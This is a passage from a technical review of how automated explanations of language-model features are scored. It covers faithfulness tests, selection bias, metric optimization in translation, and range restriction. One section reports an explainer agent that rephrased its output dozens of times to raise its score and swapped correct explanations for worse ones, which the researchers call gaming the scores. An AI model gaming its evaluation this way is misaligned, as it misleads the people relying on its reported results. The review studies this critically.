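| Token changes | 25 | 53 | 25 | 43 | 6 | 37 |
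| All three, one summary | 63 | 52 | 60 | 47 | 50 | 37 |
| All three, joined end to end | 39 | 56 | 42 | 47 | 24 | 37 |

The margins of error are two to three points. Descriptions based on activating passages, the usual method, do much better than output-centred ones on the input test. On the output test the methods are close, and in one set the usual method is nominally ahead of both output-centred ones. The difference is clearer for Gemma's residual-stream features, where output pass rates are 55% to 57% for output-centred descriptions and 49% for the usual kind. Transluce's neuron descriptions, which were chosen for their high simulation scores, do best on the input test but worse than output-centred descriptions on the output test.

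Adding output information to the activating passages raised even the input pass rate, from 44% to 60% for GPT-2's residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute part of this increase to longer descriptions, which give the sentence writer more chances to use a word that activates the feature. A description can pass even if some of the sentences don't activate the feature, as long as the average activation across them is high enough.

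They also read the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together, like business competition and war. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

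*Circuit Insights*, by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, looks for effects without steering. It traces how much an active feature contributed to each token the model then generated, by multiplying the activation, the decoder pattern and the path from there to the token's score. The researchers used this method to find that the feature for "on" helps produce "the basis of". Early features rarely contributed to the output directly, and most of the influence was on the next token.

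When tested by steering, the descriptions still had low output-side faithfulness, as did those from every other method compared, including the baselines, though scores rose in later layers. The researchers attribute this more to the features than to the descriptions. They used transcoders, whose features each add a small update that other parts of the network can duplicate, so amplifying one feature seldom changes much. A low causal score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the intervention had little effect.

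### Do input-side scores predict steering?

Many people want explanations so that they can find a feature to steer with. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares 90 dictionaries by their SAEBench detection scores and by how well their features steer. The steering test comes from AxBench, where a language model rates whether the steered text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The Kendall correlation between the two scores was 0.30, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.42, which means that, ignoring ties, they would order about 65% of pairs of dictionaries the same way. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries (0.54 with about 50 features active per token) and absent or slightly negative in the densest.

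The abstract also states that the correlation vanishes when only the features that steer best are kept. This claim rests on a correlation of −0.07 between detection scores and the *percentage gain* in steering score from selecting features. Suppose selection raises one dictionary's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second still steers better, but it gains 100% while the first gains 200%. If dictionaries with high detection scores start with higher steering scores, they can stay ahead after selection even if their percentage gains are no larger than average.

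For each feature, Arad and colleagues take the 20 tokens that its decoder pattern promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest trigger tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the words "In my experience," and measure the rank and probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest. In Gemma 2, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and few features scored high on both.

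The input score measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes. It doesn't measure whether the feature can be explained, so this result doesn't prove that features can be explained either by their inputs or by their effects. The feature that fires on "on" and promotes "the basis of" would score low, although "the word 'on'" might describe its inputs quite well. Low input scores are to be expected for late features, because they often promote the next word, which is usually different from the current one.

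The output score is useful in practice. On AxBench, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. (The advertised two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's published figures. The researchers' own run without the filter was already well above those.)

Two studies from October 2026 differ on whether scores reflect a feature's effect on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a coefficient for the link between features and answers with the measured effect of steering. Among the pairs of tasks and features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect, and in the four groups tested it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of pairs. But in *Mechanistic Interpretability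 for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), the features of a driving model that responded most to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian edited into the scene also tended to increase braking when amplified. Training a planner to drive would be expected to connect those inputs to braking, whereas language models have no such fixed pairing between what they read and what they write next.

### One incomplete score or two separate ones

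One interpretation of these results is that input-side scores are incomplete. On this view, a feature has one role, but some features show it mainly in their effects, so a low detection score may only mean that the explainer examined the feature's inputs rather than its effects. The reputation feature fits this interpretation well, as does the finding that 87% of the Gemma pairs were similar, were complementary or differed only in generality.

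Alternatively, input-side and output-side faithfulness are separate properties. The swapped decoder patterns show that they are at least logically separate, since swapping can ruin output-side faithfulness without affecting input-side faithfulness. The feature for business competition and war is a real case in which a description can be right about what activates a feature but omit its effect on the output. In practice the two properties are related, but the strength of the relation varies so much between layers, dictionaries and kinds of model that neither can substitute for the other.

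The second reading is safer for anyone designing a score, because a single number that averaged the two sides would hide whether a description was wrong about inputs or about effects. Someone who wants to detect when a model is processing errors in code needs only the input side to be right, while someone who wants to suppress that behaviour needs the output side to be right. The first reading is still good advice for explainers, which write better descriptions when they have evidence about both inputs and effects.

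### Who has checked the causal scores

Causal scores need checking as much as any other scores but have been checked far less, even though Atkinson and Feucht call one of them, the ablation score, the gold standard. Oikarinen and colleagues' tests with known answers don't cover output-side evaluation. The stability study by van der Ben and colleagues covered four input-side scores and no causal ones.

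Paulo and colleagues' random directions and shuffled explanations are equivalent to the controls Chen ran on simulation. They show that the intervention score depends on both the explanation and the feature, but not that it is higher for the better of two plausible explanations.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the most extensive check. Three graduate students took the output test for 100 features, and the judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human annotator (*p* = 0.03). In a second study, six graduate students rated descriptions directly. Their ratings broadly matched the automated results, but they rated vocabulary projection lower than expected on the output side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to notice small shifts across many texts, and note that the judge did better than the annotators in the first study. If so, human judgement is a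 weaker standard for outputs than for inputs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test guards well against rules that ignore the explanation. If all three features come from the same pool, only the description identifies the correct set of texts. But the test is lenient because the wrong sets come from random features, so a description as broad as "conflict" would probably be enough to pick out texts about war. The researchers also call the test fairly noisy.

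A test with known answers would be easier to build for effects than it was for inputs. In the last layer, adding the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the token "lemon" directly raises that logit, so the correct output-side explanation is known in advance. One could broaden the explanation to "fruit" or narrow it to "lemons in recipes", and count how often each causal score falls. This would cover only the simplest effects, just as output neurons cover only the simplest inputs, but a score that failed the test would be hard to trust on a feature in the middle of the network.

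## What happens when explanations are selected or trained for their score

Many explainers now generate several candidate explanations of a feature and keep the one with the highest score, and some are trained directly on the score. Scores then tend to rise more than faithfulness does, for two reasons. Scores contain random error, so the top candidate is often a lucky one. Scores also reward qualities other than faithfulness, so optimizing for them favors explanations with more of those qualities. Using more test passages reduces the random error but doesn't stop scores from rewarding those other qualities.

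### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose an explainer writes ten explanations of one feature. Their scores have a standard deviation σ of 0.10 and a reliability *r* of 0.2, close to the 0.24 that van der Ben and colleagues measured for fuzzing across paraphrases. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of *n* lies on average *e*ₙ standard deviations above the mean, and *e*₁₀ is 1.54. On average, only a share *r* of that lead is real:

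$$\text{apparent lead}=e_n\,\sigma,\qquad \text{real lead}=r\,e_n\,\sigma$$

The winner therefore scores 0.154 higher than the average candidate, but only 0.031 of that lead is real. The other 0.123 is luck, and it disappears when someone scores the same explanation on new passages. Writing more candidates increases the real lead, but it increases the part due to luck four times as much.

| Candidates | Apparent lead | Real lead | Luck |
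|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| 40 | 0.216 | 0.043 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.050 | 0.201 |

Selecting explanations by score pushes every feature's score upward, so averaging over many features doesn't cancel the error as it usually does with random error. Even over a thousand features, an explainer that keeps the highest-scoring of ten explanations would average about 0.15 higher than an equally good explainer that writes only one.

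*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports gains that could partly come from this effect. The system splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and then refines an explanation of each. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o writes eight candidate explanations, and the system keeps the one with the highest simulation score. Refinement raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested, compared with a version that skips refinement and takes the explanation closest to the centre of its cluster, without looking at scores.

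The paper describes a validation split of held-out passages but no further set for the final figures. With 40 equally good candidates, the best would score 2.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 between candidates could produce the whole gain. Luck would also produce the flattening curve that Liu and colleagues interpret as convergence, since the best candidate's expected lead over the mean is 1.42 standard deviations after one round, 1.77 after two and 2.16 after five. These figures overstate the luck somewhat because real candidates build on earlier ones and so aren't independent. Some of the improvement may well be real, and scoring the final explanations on unused passages would show how much.

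### What more passages can't fix

If the explainer in the first example scored its ten candidates on twenty times as many passages, the reliability would rise from 0.2 to 0.83. The winner would then score 0.075 above average, and would keep 0.063 of that lead on new passages. But if half of the lasting variation between candidates came from something else that the scorer rewards, such as short phrases that are easy to match, only 0.031 of the lead would reflect greater faithfulness. Testing on new passages from the same pipeline would not correct this, because the scorer would reward short phrases again.

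Searches that use different scores can find different explanations for the same feature. For the "stop" feature from EleutherAI, a search can end with the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" if it uses the fuzzing score, or the narrow one "'stop' after 'don't'" if it uses a generation-based score.

### Translations chosen by a metric

Machine translation researchers have measured this bias by comparing metric scores with human ratings. A translation system can produce many candidate translations of a sentence and use a metric to select one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores each candidate against all the others, treating them as reference translations, and selects the candidate with the best average score. Quality estimation (QE) decoding scores each candidate directly, using a metric that needs no reference.

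In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 candidate translations per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of 17 metrics to select one. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. These are some of the average scores over 14 language pairs. Higher is better except for MetricX, where lower is better.

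| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

On each metric, the translations chosen with that metric scored best. Choosing by MetricX also improved the XCOMET-XXL score. Earlier researchers had assumed that a second metric would give a fair evaluation, and by that standard the translations had improved.

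Professional raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than greedy ones, and in four cases they were significantly worse. One of these cases was Chinese–English translations chosen by MetricX, even though they scored significantly better than greedy ones on other neural metrics.

In one of those Chinese–English examples, a buyer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet". With either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL, the selected translation was fluent but changed the answer to mean that the seller didn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding favours fluent mistakes that recur in many candidates, because it compares candidates with each other and MetricX doesn't use the source text. Selecting translations by a single metric generally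 improved fluency in the high-resource languages but reduced accuracy for most language pairs.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by optimizing a metric. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains came mostly from fluency, and that newer models are already fluent without such optimization. If so, optimizing a metric can work well at first and then stop working once the outputs have improved in the respects the metric measures best.

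### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

In 2025, the WMT organisers published an automatic ranking before the human one. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warn that it may favour systems that re-rank their outputs with quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and that some participants had optimised their systems for metrics used in the ranking. They combined several metrics to reduce the problem. But trained metrics often agree with one another, and some participants had used GEMBA, the ranking's language-model judge, as a reward.

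The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with XCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA as rewards. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET model and GEMBA with other judges. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. This table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, on seven of the pairs where Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking. A range means the system can't be separated statistically from its neighbours.

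| English into | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Gemini's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Its rank range included first place only for Italian and Korean. The Arabic result probably arose because systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which a metric can easily miss if it isn't given the target dialect.

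The optimization seems to have had some value, because Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller open systems for ten language pairs. The final report says only that the system's rewards may explain the discrepancy, and nobody retrained the system without them. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes another case of training on a metric, Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a translation model on the preferences of a QE model. Both automatic metrics and human evaluation showed improvements.

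### Experts who scored worse than the software

The closest equivalent for feature explanations is work by Parkhamchuk and Payne in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They started by judging the explanations that EleutherAI's delphi had generated for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. They wanted each explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, be one or two short sentences long, hold in edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output.

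The two researchers found 19 of the 50 explanations faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described only the inputs of output-centred features, two were factually wrong and three were unclear or too long. One feature fires on tokens ending in "u", but its explanation was "short substrings". Another explanation used 89 words for a pattern that the researchers could describe in 14. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the criteria, which the researchers set themselves. Delphi doesn't use a feature's effects, so it could hardly have met the criterion that explanations of output-centred features describe those effects.

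They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could write text to test a hypothesis, look for counterexamples, steer the model, score its own explanation and keep notes. Human interpretability experts also wrote explanations, using prompt testing and steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and did the scoring. These are the average scores, in per cent, on the 27 features that all three methods explained.

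| Measure | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| Fuzzing | 58.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Embedding | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Average of the three | 67.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Number of features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

(The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the first figure is a detection score and the other two are averages over all three scores.)

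The agent and delphi each scored higher on 13 features, so their small difference in average score means little. The agent rarely used the steering tool, because learning about a feature's effects didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like delphi's. The researchers attribute this to the scorer. For one feature, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times to try to gain 2%, without investigating further. If all 45 phrasings were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best would be expected to score about 2.2 points above the average, which is enough to explain a gain of that size. In several runs, the agent found a correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one.

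Parkhamchuk and Payne also cite a correlation of 0.81 between the agent's and delphi's scores as a sign that the two converged on a similar style. This is weak evidence, because some features are easier to explain than others, and that alone would make the scores correlate. Their reading of the explanations is better evidence, and it sometimes shows the agent doing better than delphi. For example, delphi attributed one feature to the word "on", while the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns about television.

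A simple script tried several explanation strategies for each feature and kept the highest-scoring explanation. It outscored both delphi and the agent. The researchers concluded that every approach they tried had drifted toward gaming the scores.

### A ceiling, or a scorer that mishandles qualifications

Parkhamchuk and Payne see the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE limits how well any explanation can score. If a feature responds to many unrelated things, no short explanation of it can score well. The scores could also be low because the scorer penalizes careful explanations with several conditions, a problem they also describe. Better SAEs would address the first problem, but the second would call for better scoring.

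The scores for their first feature support the second reading. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation, which also covered "thus far" and the "to" in "to date", got 59%. Any passage that fits delphi's explanation also fits the experts', so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept the same "so far" passages. The experts' explanation could then score lower only if passages that don't activate the feature contained "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. So the scorer must have misapplied the experts' explanation, perhaps by accepting any passage with the word "to". A limit set by the feature can't explain the gap, because it would apply to both explanations.

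The results by type of feature point the same way. The researchers grouped the features by how much of their activation comes from a single token. For the most concentrated group, the experts averaged 70.0%, nearly 22 points behind the agent. For the most diffuse group, they averaged 59.5%, nearly 17 points behind delphi. If messy features were holding the experts back, they should have come closest on the simplest features. (With five features in each of these groups, only the lack of any such advantage is worth noting.)

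A ceiling on achievable scores could still explain part of the pattern for the automated methods. The best score from any of the three methods averaged 91.6% for the most concentrated group and 76.7% for the most diffuse one, but the true ceilings could be higher. The script's higher scores suggest that delphi and the agent hadn't reached a ceiling, unless the script led only by luck, because its best score was picked from several.

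The experts may also have been wrong about some features. They wrote their explanations to meet the same five criteria, and the post reports no independent ratings of them. One of their explanations, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. The experts' explanations came within two points of the others on the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the explanation. This suggests that the experts at least identified the right subject.

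The experts' explanations scored lower on 26 of 27 features, so the difference isn't due to chance. But the study covers only one layer of one model, with one scorer. Features like the first would be easy to test directly by writing sentences with "thus far" and "to date" and measuring whether the feature fires. If it does, the experts' explanation is more faithful and the scorer ranked the two explanations wrongly.

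Ordinary detection tests make this problem worse. A correct qualification seldom raises an explanation's score on random passages, but it can still cause the scorer to make mistakes. Anyone searching for the highest score will therefore learn to leave qualifications out.

### Explainers trained on scores

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the lab Transluce fine-tuned an explainer with 8 billion parameters on high-scoring descriptions and released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi and colleagues reported that these were similar in quality to a human expert's "on automated metrics". The SPAR results make that comparison hard to interpret, because careful expert explanations may score badly for reasons unrelated to their faithfulness.

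A trained explainer can outscore the labels it learned from. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports this for features of Llama 3.1 8B when a simulator does the scoring. The explainer may have averaged out mistakes in individual labels, or it may have learned a style that suits the simulator. The simulation score doesn't show which.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use the feature's own activation as the reward, which removes the language model's judgement from part of the process. They first train an explainer on existing explanations from Neuronpedia. For each of several thousand other features, the explainer then writes six candidates, and another model writes four short texts for each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces:

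$$s(e)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}(e)} a(t)$$

Direct preference optimization then trains the explainer to make the best candidate more probable and one that scored at least 15% lower less probable, where such a candidate exists. A second round repeats the process with the improved explainer.

Like other generation-based scores, this reward is lenient toward narrow explanations, and taking the maximum makes it more so. An explanation earns full reward if one text in four activates the feature strongly, and nothing checks which activating inputs it leaves out. The reward may also favour lists of trigger words. One trained explanation describes film titles that include the word "Hates", and the text written from it contains three such titles. That text produced an activation of 12.44, compared with a recorded maximum of 2.97 in ordinary text. He and colleagues see this as a strength. It does show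 that the explanation names a real trigger, but text this unusual is weak evidence of what activates the feature in practice.

The explainer was evaluated on 300 unseen features per layer, so luck accounts for little of its score. The table compares its explanations with Neuronpedia's default ones for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written texts that raise the feature's activation above half its recorded maximum. The input and output tests are adapted from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

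| Measure | Neuronpedia | Trained explainer | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 33.9 | 58.4 | 24.5 (20.2 to 28.8) |
| Input test | 49.0 | 68.0 | 19.0 (13.7 to 24.3) |
| Output test | 69.3 | 76.0 | 6.7 (0.7 to 12.7) |

The first two measures improved most. Like the reward, they have a model write text from the explanation and then measure the activation. The output test, which doesn't resemble the reward, also improved, so the explainer seems to have learned more than how to produce activating text. The gains over GPT-5's explanations were much more even, at about 5 to 6 points on each of the three measures.

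When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell at each step. They conclude that strict optimization for activation narrows an explanation's meaning. Three settings can't establish a trend by themselves, particularly since output scores varied by nearly two points between random seeds in another experiment, but a biased reward would produce this pattern.

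The best evidence for the trained explainer comes from a test with human annotators. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 features and, for each feature, chose which of two texts on similar subjects activated it. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 features with the trained explainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's. The lead over Neuronpedia is large, but the three-feature lead over Claude could easily be chance. The activating texts were all strong examples, so the annotators had little opportunity to notice that an explanation was too narrow.

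### Which remedies work

The simplest way to correct for luck is to choose the explanation on one set of passages and report its score on another. In the first example, this would lower the apparent lead from 0.154 to 0.031. A comparison between explainers also needs the same number of candidates from each. Otherwise, the difference in scores may reflect only how many attempts each one had.

Reporting a second score helps with bias only if its errors differ from the first score's. In the translation study, one neural metric couldn't reveal the bias of another. The character-based metric chrF dropped sharply for the translations chosen by MetricX, but people generally found little difference between those translations and greedy decoding. A large disagreement between two scores is therefore a reason to have people look at the outputs, because the second score may also be wrong.

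Detection and generation-based scores work well together for feature explanations because detection is lenient toward broad explanations and generation-based scores are lenient toward narrow ones. A generation-based score doesn't need a language model to judge whether a passage fits the explanation, so it avoids some of the trouble with qualifications. Neither score checks the feature's effect on the network's output.

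A candidate can also be selected using several scores together. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and took the one with the best average rank. Raters found these translations significantly better than greedy ones (*p* < 0.001), which no single metric had generally achieved. The mistranslated seller's reply is an example. The wrong translation ranked first on two metrics but scored poorly on others, so the combined ranking put a different one first. Nobody has yet run the same test on feature explanations. WMT25 also shows a limit of combining metrics. Its automatic ranking averaged five scores, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first almost everywhere because its developers had optimized metrics closely related to some of the five.

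The remaining option is a human audit, which revealed the bias in both translation studies. An audit of feature explanations should compare optimized and unoptimized explanations for the same features, without telling the raters which is which. The annotation task in *SAEExplainer* is a good starting point because people only have to match texts to a description. Adding weakly activating passages and near misses would make the test stricter, since the former expose explanations that are too narrow and the latter expose those that are too broad. The audit should also cover features whose explanations scored poorly, or it would miss careful explanations that the scorer had marked down. WMT25 had a similar problem, because the automatic ranking helped decide which systems people would evaluate, and a good system with poor metric scores might have been left out.

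## Whether old validation still holds for better explainers and scorers

A human audit covers only the explainers and scorers it tested. Much of the evidence on how well explanation scores agree with people comes from Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed. Better models can lower this agreement because the explanations may become too similar for the score to rank, or because the score may be wrong in new ways. A correlation alone doesn't show which has happened.

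### What a narrower range does to a correlation

Suppose a metric's score *m* depends on the human rating *h* through a straight line plus an error *e* that has nothing to do with *h*:

$$m = a + b\,h + e, \qquad \rho = \frac{b\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Here σ_h is the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings and σ_e that of the errors. Now the weak explainers drop out, and the spread of the ratings shrinks to *k*σ_h. The line and the errors stay the same. Replacing σ_h with *k*σ_h, and dividing top and bottom by the metric's original standard deviation, gives

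$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{k^2\rho^2 + 1-\rho^2}}$$

If the correlation was 0.8 and the spread halves, the new correlation is 0.4/√(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.55. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

| Correlation at full spread | Three quarters of the spread | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

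The metric's errors are the same size as before, but it is less useful because the differences it now has to detect are smaller.

Errors in the human ratings make the drop steeper. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, real differences in quality account for four times as much variance as rater error. Halving the spread of real quality makes the two variances equal, so the reliability falls to 0.5. If a metric's correlation with real quality fell from 0.80 to 0.55, its correlation with the ratings would then fall from 0.72 to 0.39.

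Refitting the line on the new explanations can show whether the metric itself has deteriorated. If only the range has narrowed, *b* and σ_e will be about the same as before. A smaller *b* means the metric responds less to improvements, and a larger σ_e means its errors are larger. Range restriction also can't turn a positive correlation negative, although chance can in a small sample.

### The best translation systems

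In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) repeatedly calculated each metric's correlation with human ratings, leaving out more of the weakest translation systems each time. For English–German, BLEU's correlation was 0.969 over all the systems, below 0.5 over the best ten, and negative over the best six or four. One very poor system accounted for much of the original correlation. The common older metrics declined similarly in seven of the 18 language pairs. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human assessment was sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

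Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, asked how much of this came from small samples. In four language pairs, the best systems were close to human quality, so if a metric fails on strong systems, its correlation should have fallen in all four. The correlations fell for German–English and English–German, stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. They also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

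Mathur and colleagues then kept the sample size fixed by moving a window of four or eight neighbouring systems from the bottom of the ranking to the top. They found no consistent trend in correlation as quality rose. With windows of four, BLEU's correlation for German–English was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Those two windows share three systems, so swapping one system reversed the result. They concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether reliability depends on quality, and suggested that the low correlations might come from comparing systems of nearly equal quality.

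A calculation for four systems supports their caution. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the true correlation is zero, every observed correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Even if the true correlation is 0.55, about one in six samples of four systems would show a negative correlation.

Range restriction doesn't explain some of the 2019 results. Two metrics that worked without a reference translation, UNI and UNI+, agreed better with people as weak systems were removed, in both German–English and Russian–English. Narrowing the range can't raise a correlation by itself, but removing a weak system that the metric had scored wrongly can. BERTr, which compares words by their meaning in context, also declined less than the other submitted metrics. Some metrics may therefore be better suited to strong systems, but the evidence comes from the same small samples.

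### The best summaries

The dispute in summarization is about whether metrics agree with each other. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the standard human ratings covered summaries from 2008 and 2009, most of them poor by later standards. Better summaries had no human ratings, so Peyrard used a search algorithm to produce summaries that scored highly on one of five metrics. Peyrard then compared the metrics on the summaries that beat LexRank, an older system, on at least one metric.

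The Kendall correlation between ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both compare pairs of neighbouring words, was 0.89 on the old summaries and 0.28 on the high-scoring ones. Between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, it fell from 0.53 to −0.19. Peyrard argued that a narrow range of scores couldn't be the reason for these drops, because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range and the old ones 35%. The high-scoring sample wasn't smaller either, with 102 summaries per topic against 50 in the old one.

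Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiments and found that metrics disagree in any narrow range of scores, at the bottom as well as the top. They suggest that summaries with similar scores are hard to rank because they resemble each other. They also found that other properties affect agreement, including how easy a text is to summarize.

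Peyrard's 38% is the width of the range, while a correlation depends on how the summaries are spread within it. The rule for keeping summaries may also explain some of the negative correlations, without any change in the metrics. If two unrelated scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only items that exceed 0.5 on at least one of them are kept, the correlation among the kept items is −0.36, because an item that does badly on one score must have done well on the other to be kept.

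Peyrard's practical point still holds despite the reply. If metrics rank good summaries differently, they can't all match people's rankings, and only human ratings of good summaries can show which ones don't.

WMT25 used harder texts and had people rate only those that the systems had translated most differently. Both choices have the opposite effect because they widen the range. By the formula above, a selection that doubles the spread would raise a correlation from 0.55 to 0.80. The wider range makes it easier to tell the metrics apart, but it also makes them look better than they would on ordinary text.

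### Explainers that score alike

Explainers may already be close enough for range restriction to matter. These median scores are from Paulo and colleagues, and the human explanations cover 100 features.

| Explanations written by | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
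| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Llama 8B's fuzzing and detection scores are clearly different from the rest, but the top three are within 0.01 of each other. If two explainers really differed by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across features, a study would need nearly 800 features for an 80% chance of detecting the average difference.

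Explanations that tie on fuzzing and detection may still differ in quality. On simulation, people's explanations lead by 0.06, perhaps because they identify the active tokens more precisely, which would raise simulation scores but not detection scores. It is hard to say how certain this lead is, because the printed quartiles for simulation are only 0.04 to 0.07 apart, which is surprisingly close when the same paper describes individual explanations that scored 0.04 and 0.73.

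The best evidence that fuzzing scores match human judgments is a correlation of 0.69 across 81 features. If better explainers improved the worst explanations and halved the spread in quality, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing between two strong explanations of the same feature is harder still. If they typically differ by a tenth as much as explanations of different features do, the correlation would be about 0.09. That estimate is probably too low, because the scorer tests both explanations on the same passages and some of its errors would cancel. Even so, a correlation across features is weak evidence that the scores can identify the better of two good explainers.

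### Scorers that change or disappear

Replacing the scorer can change scores as much as replacing the explainer. When Paulo and colleagues kept the explanations fixed and changed the scorer from Llama 8B to Llama 70B, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.70 to 0.76. Making the same change to the explainer raised it by the same amount. Anyone who upgrades both models at once can't tell how much of an improvement comes from the explanations. A stronger scorer doesn't always give higher scores. For example, the median detection score was 0.74 with Llama 70B as the scorer and 0.72 with Claude.

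Changing the scorer can change how features rank as well as how high they score. On 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores was 0.69 when Llama did the simulating and 0.75 when Claude did. A correlation with human ratings therefore applies only to the scorer it was measured with, and has to be measured again for a new one.

Published studies of how well scorers agree with people have mostly used scorers that are now old. Even *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, from December 2026, did not use a current closed language model as a simulator. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, larger models agreed better with people, so a frontier model from 2026 might well agree better still. But a scorer that judged every explanation perfectly would still disagree with raters wherever the raters were wrong, and an older scorer that made the same mistakes as the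 raters could correlate better with them.

Old scores are also hard to reproduce. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had produced many of Neuronpedia's stored scores, had been retired, so Chen used the open model Gemma 3 27B instead. Open weights don't fully solve this, since Chen's own run of Llama 3.1 70B didn't reproduce the stored score for the same model and features. The commercial model Jev had a fixed version number, but repeated requests didn't always return exactly the same answers.

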